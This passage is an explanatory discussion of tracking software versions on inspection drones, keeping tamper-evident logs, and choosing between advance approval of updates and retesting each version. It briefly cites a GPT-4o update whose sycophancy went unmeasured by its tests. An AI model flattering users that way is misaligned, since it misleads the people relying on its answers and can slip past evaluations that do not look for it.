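| Installation receipt | Installed on 3 June | None | Returned to version 7 on 3 June after three failed starts |
| Last confirmed version | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Date of that confirmation | 21 June | 1 June | 20 June |
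| Evidence | Attestation quote and known-answer test | Attestation quote and known-answer test | Attestation quote and known-answer test |
| Status on 22 June | Version 8, confirmed one day ago | Unknown for 21 days; complete copy of version 8 in slot B | Version 7, confirmed two days ago |

A server that keeps only one version per drone would have to guess for drone 17, showing either version 8, which was sent, or version 7, which the drone last reported. The drone may have installed version 8 at its next start, tried it and gone back, or never restarted. The server should therefore record the current version as "unknown", alongside the last confirmed version and its date.

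If the classifier writes the manifest's hash into every results file, the crew's copy of the survey can help show whether version 7 or version 8 overlooked the crack. That hash is only recorded by the drone itself, but if the drone also stored a quote at each start, the investigator can check it once someone has retrieved the drone. Without either record, nobody may ever find out which version it was, and the developer won't know which model to fix.

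Three weeks without contact from a drone should prompt a call to its crew. If one drone in ten is out of reach in an ordinary week, and the weeks are independent, one in a thousand will be out of reach for three weeks running. In a fleet of 100, that would be rare enough to justify the call. Drones in storage make long gaps in contact more common, so the record should also state which drones are stored.

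Old information can also mislead the developer. The check in Regulation No. 156 uses the last known configuration, which for drone 17 dates from 1 June. If the crew replaced its camera on 5 June, the server would offer the drone a package for the old camera, and the drone's own hardware check would have to reject it.

Each receipt needs two dates, the one the drone reported and the one when the server received the message, because the drone's clock may be wrong. Corrections should be added as new entries, with the old ones left unchanged. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, and the power company keeps a copy of the latest hash, the operator cannot rewrite the record after an accident without being detected.

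A hash identifies a file but can't recreate it, so an investigator who wants to run the photo of the broken insulator through version 8 needs the 20-megabyte model, its settings and a working board. The 10,000 test photos take up another 20 gigabytes, which is little for a ground server. Regulation No. 156 requires approval documents to remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends, whereas the AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. A missed crack can take more than six months to break an insulator, so the operator should keep the drone's logs for as long as anyone relies on the survey.

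### Approving changes in advance or retesting every version

Both approaches require the developer to test each version. The FDA approves the test method and the pass marks in advance, and the manufacturer then applies them itself. The approaches differ on whether someone outside the company should see the results before each release.

The main argument for advance approval is that delay can do harm. In the earlier frost example, version 7 misses 16 more cracks per survey than version 8. If the drone makes one such survey a week, an eight-week outside review means missing 128 more cracks. According to the Ropes & Gray (2024) summary of the FDA's guidance, plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. A slow review also encourages developers to save up changes and release them together, which makes a fault harder to trace to its cause.

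A complete retest can also be impractical, because ruling out rare failures in a staged release can take 30 weeks, and a developer who retrains every month could not repeat that for each version. So even a rule that requires retesting every version usually means running a set of regression tests.

However, the pass marks in a plan are set before anyone knows how the updates will fail. Version 8 would pass a plan that set only an overall mark, but its errors on rusty insulators would make it fail the plan above, which also limits the loss in each condition. OpenAI's tests of its GPT-4o update likewise looked good because none of them measured sycophancy. An outside reviewer might have asked for a sycophancy test.

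Small losses can also add up. If the plan allowed each version to score two points lower than its predecessor in any condition, five updates could lower the score by ten points without breaking a rule. The plan has to set the limit relative to the version that the authority approved.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries 20 bad models has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Fresh test photos for each candidate do not prevent this, since every attempt is another chance. The plan should therefore require the developer to report failed candidates and make the pass mark stricter as their number grows.

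For the survey classifier, advance approval with these limits seems the better choice because the operator can return to version 7, people can check a sample of the photos, and waiting has serious drawbacks. For a weapon or a model that steers a vehicle among people, one wrong decision may be irreversible, so independent review of each version is worth a longer delay.

Urgent security repairs need their own rule in either case. The power company could agree in advance that the operator may replace the runtime if the model's results on the drone's 300 test photos still match the recorded ones within the tolerance. Because 300 photos can easily miss a rare change, the developer should repeat the full test afterwards, while the repaired drones keep flying.
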